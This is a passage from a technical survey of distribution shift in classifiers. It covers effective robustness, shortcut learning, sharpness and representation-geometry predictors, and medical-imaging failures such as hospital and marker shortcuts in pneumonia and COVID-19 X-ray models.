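If more accurate models usually do better after a shift, a method can raise OOD accuracy without making a model any more robust than others of equal ID accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced effective robustness to separate the two effects. Let $\beta(a)$ be the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for a standard model with ID accuracy $a$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is

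$$\mathrm{acc}_Q(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_P(f)).$$

They also defined relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy compared with the same model without the intervention. A method can improve effective robustness but worsen relative robustness. Suppose a standard model scores 76% before a shift and 60% after it, while a modified model scores 60% before and 52% after. If the line predicts 45% after the shift for a model that scores 60% before it, the modified model has an effective robustness of $+7$ points but a relative robustness of $-8$. It loses less accuracy than expected, but the standard model is more accurate on both test sets.

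Adversarially trained models showed this pattern on video. Taori and colleagues compared accuracy on a single frame with accuracy on the worst neighbouring frame, where the neighbouring frames look almost the same to a person. On two video datasets, the adversarially trained models had average effective robustness of $+6.7$ and $+4.9$ points. Their relative robustness, measured for ResNet-50 models, averaged $-8.5$ and $-0.7$ points.

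The smoothness explanation predicts some protection against such small changes, but the benefit mostly disappeared under larger natural shifts. Across the models with some robustness intervention or extra training data, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of $-0.05$ with resistance to adversarial attacks and 0.24 with resistance to artificial corruptions such as blur and noise. One exception was ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, where an adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of $+22.7$ points and a relative robustness of $+5.7$. Adversarial training can therefore help with a natural shift, but robustness to attacks is generally a poor predictor of robustness to natural shifts.

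Training on much larger datasets was the only intervention that helped across several natural shifts, but the gains were small and uneven. The best such model, trained on a collection of 300 million images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2, where the line predicted a loss of 8.6. Another model trained on the same collection had slightly negative effective robustness. Overlap between the extra images and the test images could also inflate the gains. Effective robustness didn't change when Taori and colleagues trained on random fractions of ImageNet, so the number of images alone probably doesn't explain the gains.

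### Does the line rule out shortcuts?

A model that gains ID accuracy by using a shortcut should lose accuracy when the shortcut fails. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many popular test sets don't shift spurious correlations in a harmful way, so they can't measure robustness to that harm. On their account, a tight upward line is a sign of this problem with the benchmarks, not evidence that spurious correlations rarely matter.

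To see how much the shift matters, suppose a core coordinate and a shortcut coordinate each equal the label plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. A classifier gives weight 1 to the core coordinate and weight $v$ to the shortcut. After the shift, the shortcut's average is $m$ times the label.

| Weight $v$ on the shortcut | ID accuracy | Shortcut half as strong ($m = 0.5$) | Shortcut uninformative ($m = 0$) | Shortcut reversed ($m = -1$) |
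|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 85.6% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

When the shortcut is half as strong, both classifiers that use it are still more accurate than the one that ignores it. The last two columns are the only ones where higher ID accuracy always goes with lower OOD accuracy. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* derives a similar condition, that a benchmark is reliable for this purpose if non-causal correlations reverse or become weak enough after the shift. It also reports that benchmarks where these correlations reverse don't show a strong positive relation between ID and OOD accuracy.

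Yet an upward line can appear even when a reversed shortcut causes all the extra errors. Suppose every model gives equal weight to both coordinates, and the models differ only in how clearly they extract the core feature. If the core feature's average is 2 instead of 1, accuracy is 98.3% before the reversal and 76.0% after it. If the average is 3, accuracy is 99.8% before and 92.1% after. The two accuracies rise together because the line reflects differences between models, and these models all rely equally on the shortcut. A downward line need not come from a shortcut alone, since label noise can also help reverse the relation.

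Pooling OOD images can also hide a shortcut. Suppose model B has higher ID accuracy than model A. On three fifths of the OOD images, B scores 55% and A scores 60%, but on the rest B scores 80% and A scores 50%. B's overall OOD accuracy is then 65%, compared with 56% for A. Salaudeen and colleagues searched widely used benchmarks for groups of images on which higher ID accuracy predicts lower OOD accuracy. They found such groups, some containing more than half of the test set. A search over many possible groups can produce this pattern by chance, so the best check is to test it on models not used in the search. The images within each group shared recognisable content, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

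### Sharpness as a predictor

Researchers have also looked for properties of the trained weights that predict robustness. One candidate is sharpness, which is how fast the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. The bound of Zou and colleagues gives one reason to expect networks with lower sharpness to do better after a shift, and two widely used training methods are based on a similar idea.

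Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. It minimises

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le r} \hat R_{\text{train}}(w + \delta),$$

where $r$ is the size of the neighbourhood. At each step, it moves to nearby weights with a higher loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Weight averaging instead takes the mean of the weights that a network passes through during training. Cha and colleagues proposed a version called SWAD in 2021 and attributed its gains on new domains to flatter minima.

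In a linear model, averaging the weights over one training run doesn't remove weights left over from initialisation, because they stay the same throughout the run, though averaging may help for other reasons. Averaging the weights from four runs with independent initial weights would halve the typical size of these leftover weights.

Sharpness is also hard to measure because rescaling a model's weights can change it without changing the model's predictions. Suppose a model computes $abx$ with two weights, $a$ and $b$. The settings $a = b = 1$ and $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$ give the same predictions. With squared error and $x = 1$, however, the total curvature is proportional to $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 for the first setting and about 100 for the second. Researchers therefore use measures that don't change under this kind of rescaling.

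Even with such measures, flatness is an unreliable guide to generalisation. In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues studied networks trained from scratch on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and fine-tuned CLIP and BERT models. Sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation. It correlated more with training settings such as the learning rate, and in several cases the sharper models made fewer out-of-distribution errors.

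*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compared image networks trained with and without weight decay, data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Networks trained with these methods often reached sharper minima, but they were also often more accurate and more robust to corrupted images. SAM is designed to find flatter minima, yet it often produced sharper ones by the paper's sharpness measures.

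Sharpness may depend partly on the function the network has to learn. When Mason-Williams and colleagues made the decision boundary tighter in artificial two-class tasks, sharpness could rise even though the networks still classified all new examples correctly. A network separating two classes that lie close together has to change its output quickly between them, so its sharpness reflects the task rather than memorisation of the training data.

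Flatter minima went with a smaller gap between training and test performance among networks trained without regularisation, but not among those trained with both augmentation and SAM. A researcher who pooled all the networks could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about either group.

### The geometry of representations

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for predictors of generalization failure in the encoder's output. They trained ResNets, VGG networks and three other kinds of image network on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, weight decay, optimiser and seed. All the networks had training accuracy above 99% and test accuracy between 88% and 95%. They then froze each encoder, trained a new linear classifier on images from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, and measured its accuracy. These images belonged to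 new classes, so this tested whether the encoder had kept information that its original task didn't require.

The representations of all images in one class form a cloud of points. Chou and colleagues described these clouds with three quantities.

- The effective dimension $D$ is roughly the number of directions in which the clouds extend, with more weight on the points that matter for separating the classes.
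- The effective radius $R$ is the spread of the clouds relative to their centres.
- The utility $\Psi$ lies between 0 and 1. It is low when the network has compressed the clouds more than separating them requires.

Together they determine how easily a linear classifier can separate $k$ clouds. Project the representations onto randomly chosen directions, and let $N$ be the smallest number of directions that leaves the classes separable at least half the time. Then

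$$N = \frac{k\,D}{\Psi\,(1 + R^{-2})}.$$

For two classes with $R = 1$ and $\Psi = 0.9$, $N$ is about 11 when $D = 10$ and about 6 when $D = 5$, so a lower dimension makes the training classes easier to separate.

Lower dimension and lower utility each predicted worse accuracy on new classes. Both relations were strong across architectures, model sizes and optimisers. The participation ratio, a simpler measure of dimension, also predicted this accuracy well. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of a class's cloud along its $i$th principal direction, this ratio is $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$. It equals 10 if ten directions have equal variance, but only about 1.2 if one of the ten has variance 91 and the others each have variance 1.

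Several common measures did much worse. In-distribution accuracy, the sparsity of the representation and the covariance between its coordinates were only weakly and inconsistently related to accuracy on new classes. Measures of the network's confidence, and of how far each class's representations had collapsed towards a single point, were also weaker or less consistent. Numerical rank, which counts the directions with non-negligible variance, did well in most settings but failed in a few.

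Chou and colleagues next applied the dimension and utility measures to 20 pretrained architectures, each available with two versions of its weights. Version 2 always had the higher ImageNet accuracy. They predicted that the version with both higher dimension and higher utility would do better on nine other datasets, and made no prediction when the measures disagreed or the differences were too small. The table gives three examples, with accuracies in per cent.

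| Model | $D$ | $\Psi$ | ImageNet | Flowers | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet X 1.6GF, version 1 | 11.35 | 0.935 | 77.0 | 88.3 | 54.0 | 40.4 |
| RegNet X 1.6GF, version 2 | 9.19 | 0.908 | 79.7 | 79.2 | 40.5 | 23.0 |
| Wide ResNet-50, version 1 | 9.19 | 0.914 | 78.5 | 81.1 | 42.3 | 27.6 |
| Wide ResNet-50, version 2 | 10.59 | 0.925 | 81.6 | 82.3 | 47.5 | 28.0 |
| ViT-H/14, version 1 | 9.89 | 0.946 | 85.7 | 99.6 | 85.5 | 46.9 |
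| ViT-H/14, version 2 | 8.32 | 0.907 | 88.6 | 99.6 | 88.9 | 55.2 |

The predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Chou and colleagues contrast this with 37% for choosing the version with higher ImageNet accuracy, but that figure appears to cover all 20 architectures. Based on their published accuracies, the same method is right in about 32% of the 126 comparisons.

However, the opposite rule, always choosing the version with lower ImageNet accuracy, would have been correct about 67% of the time. The geometric measures did only slightly better, because they favoured version 1 for 13 of the 14 architectures in these comparisons. The two versions also came from different training recipes, and a recipe could separately compress the representation and harm transfer. The experiment on pretrained models therefore gives limited evidence that the geometry itself matters. The CIFAR-10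 experiment gives stronger evidence because it varied training settings within each architecture.

Chou and colleagues interpret low dimension as a sign that a network relies on a few specialised features, which they connect with shortcut learning. But a network that relied only on core features could also have a low dimension. To tell cows from camels, for example, it needs the animal's overall shape but can discard its coat pattern. If the new task is to tell breeds of cow apart, the network will make errors because it discarded the pattern, even though it never used a shortcut.

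The results also don't hold for every shift. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which keep the original classes, ID accuracy was the best predictor and the geometric measures were no longer consistently related to OOD accuracy. A higher dimension isn't always better either, because untrained networks have very high dimension and generalise poorly. The relation therefore applies only among trained networks with similar ID accuracy.

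### Errors that the confidence score misses

Representations can also help predict which individual answers are wrong. The usual warning sign is low confidence, measured by the highest probability the classifier gives to any label. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that this score is a single number computed from many features. For a vision transformer with 768 features, a very small change in the representation affects the score through its component along one direction and has almost no effect through its components along the 767 perpendicular directions.

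Their detector, CANARY, looks for unusual values in directions that the confidence score tends to neglect. It removes the 512 directions in which the representations of correctly classified training images vary most, which leaves 256 for that transformer. It then measures how far a new image lies, in the remaining directions, from training images of the predicted class. Finally, it converts the distance and the confidence into scores between 0 and 1, where low values are suspicious, and combines them as

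$$S = c \ln s_{\text{conf}} + (1 - c) \ln s_{\text{dist}}.$$

Shin and Kim choose the weight $c$ using only ID data. With $c = 0.9$, an image with a confidence score of 0.8 and a distance score of 0.01 has $S \approx -0.66$. A second image, with a confidence score of 0.6 and a distance score of 0.5, has $S \approx -0.53$. CANARY therefore rates the first image as riskier, even though the classifier is more confident about it.

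CANARY was tested on five networks, each under 77 shifts. It ranked correct answers above errors at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of the 385 cases, though its advantage was often small. Average AUC across the shifts rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for the vision transformer and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for EfficientNet-B4, whose confidence score was less reliable. The gains were largest on natural shifts.

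Any smooth score computed from 768 features has at least 767 neglected directions, in which it doesn't change locally, however the network was trained. Whether a direction is unconstrained depends on the training loss, so the 767 neglected directions are not necessarily unconstrained. A classifier may also be very sensitive along an unconstrained direction, in which case its confidence would change too.

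CANARY's success fits the idea that shifts push representations in directions that varied little during training. It doesn't show that this movement causes the errors, because unusual images may be harder to classify anyway. Researchers could test this by resetting the unusual component of each representation to a typical value before it reaches the last layer. If this corrected many wrong answers, the component would be a cause of those errors.

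Shin and Kim also note that CANARY misses errors on images whose representations look typical of the wrong class. A shortcut could produce such errors. If an encoder mainly represents the ground, its representation of a cow on sand may resemble that of a typical camel.

### Drift towards a constant prediction

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that, across eight datasets of images and text, networks' predictions often moved towards a constant as the inputs moved further from the training data. The constant was usually close to the best prediction available without looking at the input. For an ordinary classifier, that means giving each label a probability equal to its frequency in training. If leftover weights dominated a network's response to unfamiliar images, its predictions might instead have become erratic as the shift grew.

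Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the later layers. The weights there respond mainly to a few directions that training representations occupy. Representations of unfamiliar inputs lie less in those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The remaining signal comes mostly from the bias terms, which are constants that each layer adds regardless of the input.

Suppose 70% of training images show cows and the rest show camels. A classifier's score for "cow" is a bias of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ plus a contribution from the image. For a typical camel this contribution is $-4$, which gives a 4% probability of "cow". If a shift reduces the contribution to a quarter of its size, the probability rises to 46%. If the shift reduces it to a tenth, the probability rises to 61%, and the classifier labels the camel a cow.

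The earlier example of feature contamination is similar because a cool tint stops neurons from firing and moves the score towards zero. But any shift that weakens the features a network relies on could have this effect, so the drift doesn't show that contamination is the cause. It is evidence against the idea that leftover weights usually produce large, arbitrary outputs under such shifts. Leftover weights may still matter for deliberately chosen perturbations, and Kang and colleagues report that adversarial inputs are an exception to the drift. A reversed shortcut is another likely exception, because sand still gives the classifier a strong signal for "camel".

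### Predictors and causes

Comparisons across models can mislead when groups of models differ in both the predictor and the outcome. Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, studied this with 116 models of images, text, proteins and other data. They compared statistics of the pretrained weights with each model's drop in accuracy after a shift. When they pooled all the models, the best single statistic had a rank correlation of only 0.245 with the drop. When they divided the models into 15 groups by architecture and training objective and chose the best statistic for each group, the average absolute correlation was 0.824.

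The relation between a statistic and the loss of accuracy often changed sign between groups of models. For example, BERT-like text models tended to lose more accuracy when each layer's weights were spread more evenly over different directions, while protein models tended to lose less. Pooling such groups makes the opposite relations cancel. Bae and colleagues' groups also differed in their training data and in the shift used to test them, so architecture may not be why the sign changed.

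Model size was a fairly good predictor. Within the same groups, parameter count had an average correlation of 0.686 and matched or beat the chosen statistic in six of them. This average also ignores the sign of the correlation, so it doesn't mean that larger models were always more robust.

The high correlations within groups call for caution because the groups were small, and four of them contained only five models. With five models, an unrelated statistic has a rank correlation of at least 0.8, positive or negative, about 13% of the time. With seven unrelated statistics, at least one would reach that level about 63% of the time. To guard against such chance correlations, Bae and colleagues recorded predictions for three new model families before testing them. All three predicted directions were right, but two of the tests compared only two models each.

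A property that reliably predicts robustness does not necessarily cause it. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial blur and brightness changes predicted effective robustness on some natural shifts better than other artificial tests did. But models trained on blurred or brightened images had little effective robustness on those shifts. Some other property probably made certain models robust to both the artificial changes and the natural shifts.

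Changing the predictor directly is a better test if the outcome measure is suitable. Bae and colleagues projected the representations of language models onto 64 directions. This reduced the loss of accuracy after a shift by 24%, while the models kept 87.5% of their in-distribution accuracy. A model that scored 80% before the shift and 60% after it would then score 70% before and about 55% after, so the gap would be smaller but the model would make more errors on both kinds of data.

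## Natural shifts and classifiers in use

When a classifier fails at a new hospital or in a new state, several things have usually changed at once, none of them introduced by researchers. Researchers can still narrow down the cause by varying one factor at a time. Many of the best-studied cases come from medical imaging, because hospitals differ in their patients, scanners and the way they label images.

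### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. They trained a DenseNet-121 to detect pneumonia and tested it on new patients. The table gives its AUCs.

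| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Most of the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in the last row comes from pooling two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates, not from a failure to transfer to Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and only 1.2% of NIH's. AUC compares pairs of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without. In about 74% of the pooled pairs, the X-ray with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. A model that only recognised the hospital would rank all of those pairs correctly, along with half of the 25% that come from a single hospital. This accounts for the AUC of 0.861 that Zech and colleagues obtained by sorting the X-rays by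 hospital alone. The classifier trained on both hospitals scored only 0.733 and 0.805 when tested within each one, so it did no worse in Indiana than at the hospitals it was trained on.

A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, partly from the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right. To find out whether recognising the hospital affects pneumonia detection, Zech and colleagues drew five training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were split between the hospitals.

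| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC, both pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

This is good evidence that the classifiers used the hospital as a shortcut, since the pooled score rose whenever the hospital predicted the label. The evidence that the shortcut lowered scores in Indiana is weaker. All four unbalanced sets gave lower scores there than the balanced one, but Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the balanced set's score (0.645 to 0.819) includes three of the other four scores.

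The hospital cue can't explain why the network trained only on NIH data did worse at Mount Sinai, because all its training images came from one hospital. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist merely mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, so the same image could have had different labels at the two hospitals. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays also came from patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. A network trained at one hospital can still use scanner cues. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the wards used different makes of portable scanner, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate these influences.

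### COVID-19 and the marker in the corner

Early in the pandemic, several groups trained COVID-19 classifiers on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any consistent difference between the sources could predict the label. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images, gathered from publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. They built a second from 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays taken in one region of Spain. When they trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on the other, the AUCs fell from 0.992 to 0.76 and from 0.995 to 0.70. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the classifiers lost 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing.

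DeGrave and colleagues tested two other explanations for the loss in performance. Simpler models, including logistic regression on fixed features, lost just as much, which counts against excess model capacity as the cause. The Spanish data might also have used a different meaning of "positive", since its labels came from laboratory tests and some infected patients have normal X-rays. But the loss persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

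They ruled out two rival explanations and concluded that shortcuts were the best one remaining, but other explanations are still possible, such as directions that hardly varied in either training set. Their direct test, in which they swapped the left–right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, is more convincing. The negative image's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost exactly one half, while the positive image's fell only slightly, to about 99%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect, so the classifier clearly used the marker. One pair of images can't show how much of the lost AUC was due to markers, but covering the markers in every image from the other dataset and measuring how much the AUC recovers would give an estimate.

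A good score at a new hospital doesn't rule out shortcuts either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If one of these features is related to COVID-19 in both, a classifier can use it and still pass an external test.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to check a dataset for shortcuts before training a diagnostic model on it. The researchers built classifiers that respond only to one cue, such as sharpness, and tested whether these could tell positive from negative X-rays. The classifiers could do so in COVIDx, a public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The method shows whether a particular shortcut is available, but not whether a network will use it, and it can miss cues that nobody thought to test.

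It is unclear whether any of these classifiers affected patients. Imaging Technology News reported evidence that several hospitals had deployed one of them, COVID-Net, possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent.

A classifier can also get worse without a change of hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) studied a COVID-19 classifier whose AUC was 0.76 on a set of 9,860 patients ending in February 2021 and 0.67 on a set of 5,893 patients from the same institution ending in January 2022. By then, vaccines and new variants had changed the disease, so a given X-ray may have implied a different probability of infection. The mix of patients may also have changed, and the two AUCs aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

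The cause was clearer for the tissue images that Aguilar and colleagues studied, because converting them to a common stain recovered about 94% of the AUC lost at a new hospital.

### A failure that accuracy alone would hide

In *Anatomy of a Failure* (2026), Oh, Kwark and colleagues compared two kinds of image of the same prostate tissue. They scanned 51 sections from 14 patients in ten infrared bands, which carry chemical information, then stained the sections and photographed them in colour. They cut the images into 9,639 tiles, of which 31% contained tumour, and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each kind of image. The accuracies below are averages over 15 random splits of the patients into training and test groups.

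| Input | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stained tissue | 90.1% | 83.9% |
| Infrared | 87.6% | 76.4% |
| Artificial stained images, computed from infrared | 89.5% | 83.2% |
| Infrared, compressed to three channels by a trained network | 86.1% | 74.3% |

Always answering "no tumour" would score about 69%, so an accuracy of 76.4% for infrared is less impressive than it might seem on its own. The third row shows that the infrared images contained enough information to do better. The fourth suggests that having ten channels instead of three wasn't the problem, and two other ways of compressing the images did even worse.

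Oh and colleagues then removed all spatial detail by replacing every tile with its average colour or spectrum, and retrained the networks. Test accuracy fell by more than 20 points for stained tissue but by less than 0.5 for infrared. The infrared network had therefore gained almost nothing from the shapes of cells and glands. Deleting weights or resetting whole layers also harmed it less than the stained-tissue network, which suggests it left much of its capacity unused.

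The proposed cause is simplicity bias. The average spectrum alone was enough to classify 82.6% of the training tiles, so the remaining errors put little pressure on the network to learn tissue structure. Oh and colleagues also trained a separate network on each band, and those trained on more informative bands were less sensitive to fine detail. This supports the explanation, but it is only a correlation across ten bands, which may differ in how clearly they show that detail. The spectrum predicted tumours almost as well in new patients, at 76.0%, so it isn't a shortcut in the usual sense. Simplicity bias can thus raise errors by keeping a network from learning a second useful feature, even when the first remains reliable.

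Methods designed to remove shortcuts helped only a little. The best, Just Train Twice, reached 80.4%, while a network given both the infrared and the artificial stained images reached 84.7%. All the patients came from one clinic, and each test group had only about four patients, so the study provides little evidence about performance at new hospitals. Experts also labelled the tumours using the stained images, which may have favoured networks trained on those images. However, Oh and colleagues cite work by O'Leary and colleagues in which spatial context did improve infrared classification, and suggest that labelling individual pixels instead of whole tiles explains the improvement.

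### Changed inputs and changed relations

If the same input now has a different label, even a smooth classifier with no leftover weights will get it wrong, so we need to know how much of a loss in performance comes from new inputs and how much from a new relation between input and label. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) estimates both for tabular data, in which each example is a row of features such as age and occupation.

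They used a method by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky. Let $r_P(x)$ be a classifier's average loss on examples with input $x$ before the shift, and $r_Q(x)$ the same after it. Let $S$ be a distribution over inputs that are reasonably common both before and after, with density proportional to $p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$. The increase in risk is then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb E_S[r_P] - \mathbb E_P[r_P]}_{\text{inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb E_S[r_Q - r_P]}_{\text{relation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb E_Q[r_Q] - \mathbb E_S[r_Q]}_{\text{inputs}}.$$

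The middle term compares the same inputs before and after the shift, so it isolates the changed relation.

Suppose that office workers make up 80% of the training data and farmers 20%, and that these shares swap after the shift. The classifier's error stays at 10% for office workers but rises from 20% to 40% for farmers, so overall error rises from 12% to 34%. The shared distribution $S$ is half office workers and half farmers, which makes the three terms 3, 10 and 9 points. The method therefore attributes 12 points to the inputs and 10 to the relation. But if only the shares had changed, error would have risen by 6 points, to 18%. The third term is larger than the first because it counts the extra farmers at their new error rate, so the split depends partly on the order of the changes.

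Wang and colleagues applied this approach to 172 pairs of distributions from eight datasets and found that changed relations were the most common kind of shift. The table shows seven of the pairs, all natural except the last, which is artificial.

| Prediction | Training data → test data | Larger source of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Income of at least \$50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | Relation, by far |
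| Moved house in the past year | Mississippi → Hawaii | Relation, by far |
| Taxi ride of at least 30 minutes | New York → Bogotá | Relation, by far |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | Relation |
| Severe road accident | California → Oregon | Relation |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | Inputs |
| Income of at least \$50,000 | Younger → older Californians | Inputs, by far |

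The overall count depends heavily on a single US census survey. In the study's first version, three tasks from that survey each supplied 50 test states or territories. The result also may not extend to photographs, since the correct label for a photo of a cow is the same in every country.

Methods designed for robustness did no better overall than ordinary ones. Ensembles of decision trees were among the most accurate after six of the seven shifts, but they lost about as much accuracy as other methods. Finding out who was affected was more useful. Between California and Puerto Rico, the relation between features and label changed most for college-educated people in business and education jobs. Wang and colleagues suspected language, since Spanish predominates in Puerto Rico, and added each person's English proficiency to the data. This improved accuracy in Puerto Rico for all 22 methods but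 made no significant difference in South Dakota. Part of the apparent change in the relation was therefore due to a missing input, which no reweighting of the nine original features could have supplied.

Shortcuts can also show up as a change in the relation between features and labels. When an animal's shape is ambiguous, grass in the background helps identify it in training, but if cows move to sand, the probability of "cow" for the same photograph changes. To check for this, one can repeat the analysis without the suspected feature. If the relation between the remaining features and the label is stable, ignoring that feature may help. If the relation changes for every useful set of features, choosing a different set will not prevent the loss of accuracy.

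This analysis is much harder for X-rays, because it needs inputs that could have come from either distribution. Almost no images qualify when a network can identify the hospital more than 99.9% of the time. Researchers could instead hold the labelling standard fixed by asking the same radiologists to label X-rays from both hospitals, or hold the disease fixed by scanning the same patients on both hospitals' machines.

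### Do causal features transfer better?

If spurious features cause most of the loss, a model restricted to causes of the label should lose less. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tabular tasks in areas such as health and employment. They used published research and expert advice to sort each task's features by their causal relation to the label. For diabetes, for example, they classed education and past smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect. They classed obesity as only arguably causal, because diabetes treatment can also affect weight.

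Models that used all the features were more accurate than those that used only causal features in all 16 tasks, both before and after the shift. Adding effects of the label to the causal features also improved accuracy after the shift. Some of this is unsurprising, since the causal models used far fewer features, such as 5 of 7,491 for predicting deaths in hospital. But they also lost at least as much accuracy between domains, which bears more directly on the spurious-correlation explanation. If non-causal features had caused most of the loss, removing them should have reduced it.

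In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) looked at three of the tasks where the causal models did worst. Many features that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, were among those whose relation to the label changed most. For many non-causal features, that relation stayed stable. A missing cause could explain this, much as English proficiency did for Puerto Rico.

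Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case in which causal features do win. In simplified form, the target is

$$y = ax + su + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $u$ is the combined contribution of the others, and the noise has variance 1. In training $s = 1$, and the shift changes $s$. If $x$ and $u$ are independent and $u$ has mean zero and variance $v$, a regression on everything has an expected squared error of $1 + v(1-s)^2$ after the shift. A regression on $x$ alone has $1 + vs^2$. With $v = 1$ and $s = -1$, the errors are 5 and 2, so the causal model is much better. But the two are equal at $s = 0.5$, so a non-causal feature is worth using as long as it keeps more than half its original strength.

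In theory, causal prediction has the smallest worst-case error when features may change by any amount. Nastl and Hardt's result suggests that the shifts in their datasets were milder than that, or that the datasets lacked important causes. The result is evidence against treating every non-causal feature as a shortcut, but it doesn't weaken the X-ray evidence, where the link between marker and disease came from how the dataset was assembled and there was no reason to expect it elsewhere.

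### Pretrained models and their training data

CLIP encoders handle many shifts that cause ordinary ImageNet classifiers to fail. They may generalise better to unfamiliar kinds of image, or their training data may already have included those kinds. CLIP stayed robust when researchers removed near-copies of the test images from its training data, so those copies can't be the main reason for its robustness.

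But the filtered data still contained millions of drawings and paintings, and CLIP did worse on drawings when Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained it only on natural images. Its robustness to drawings therefore seems to depend on training on many drawings, though these need not include the ones in the test.

Training on drawings could help by making style vary, which constrains how the network responds to style, and by weakening any link between an object and its photographic texture. The network also learns what particular objects look like when drawn. To separate this last effect from the others, an experiment could add drawings only of objects that don't appear in the test. If training on drawings of furniture and tools improved accuracy on drawn cows, variation in style would explain much of the benefit. Otherwise, CLIP would probably need drawings of the animals themselves.

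The developers of the leading vision-language models don't publish their full training data, so outsiders can't filter it this way. A high score on sketches or on X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital may mean either that the model generalises well or that its training set contained similar images. Testing on newly collected images can rule out exact copies in the training set, but the set may still contain millions of older images of the same kind.
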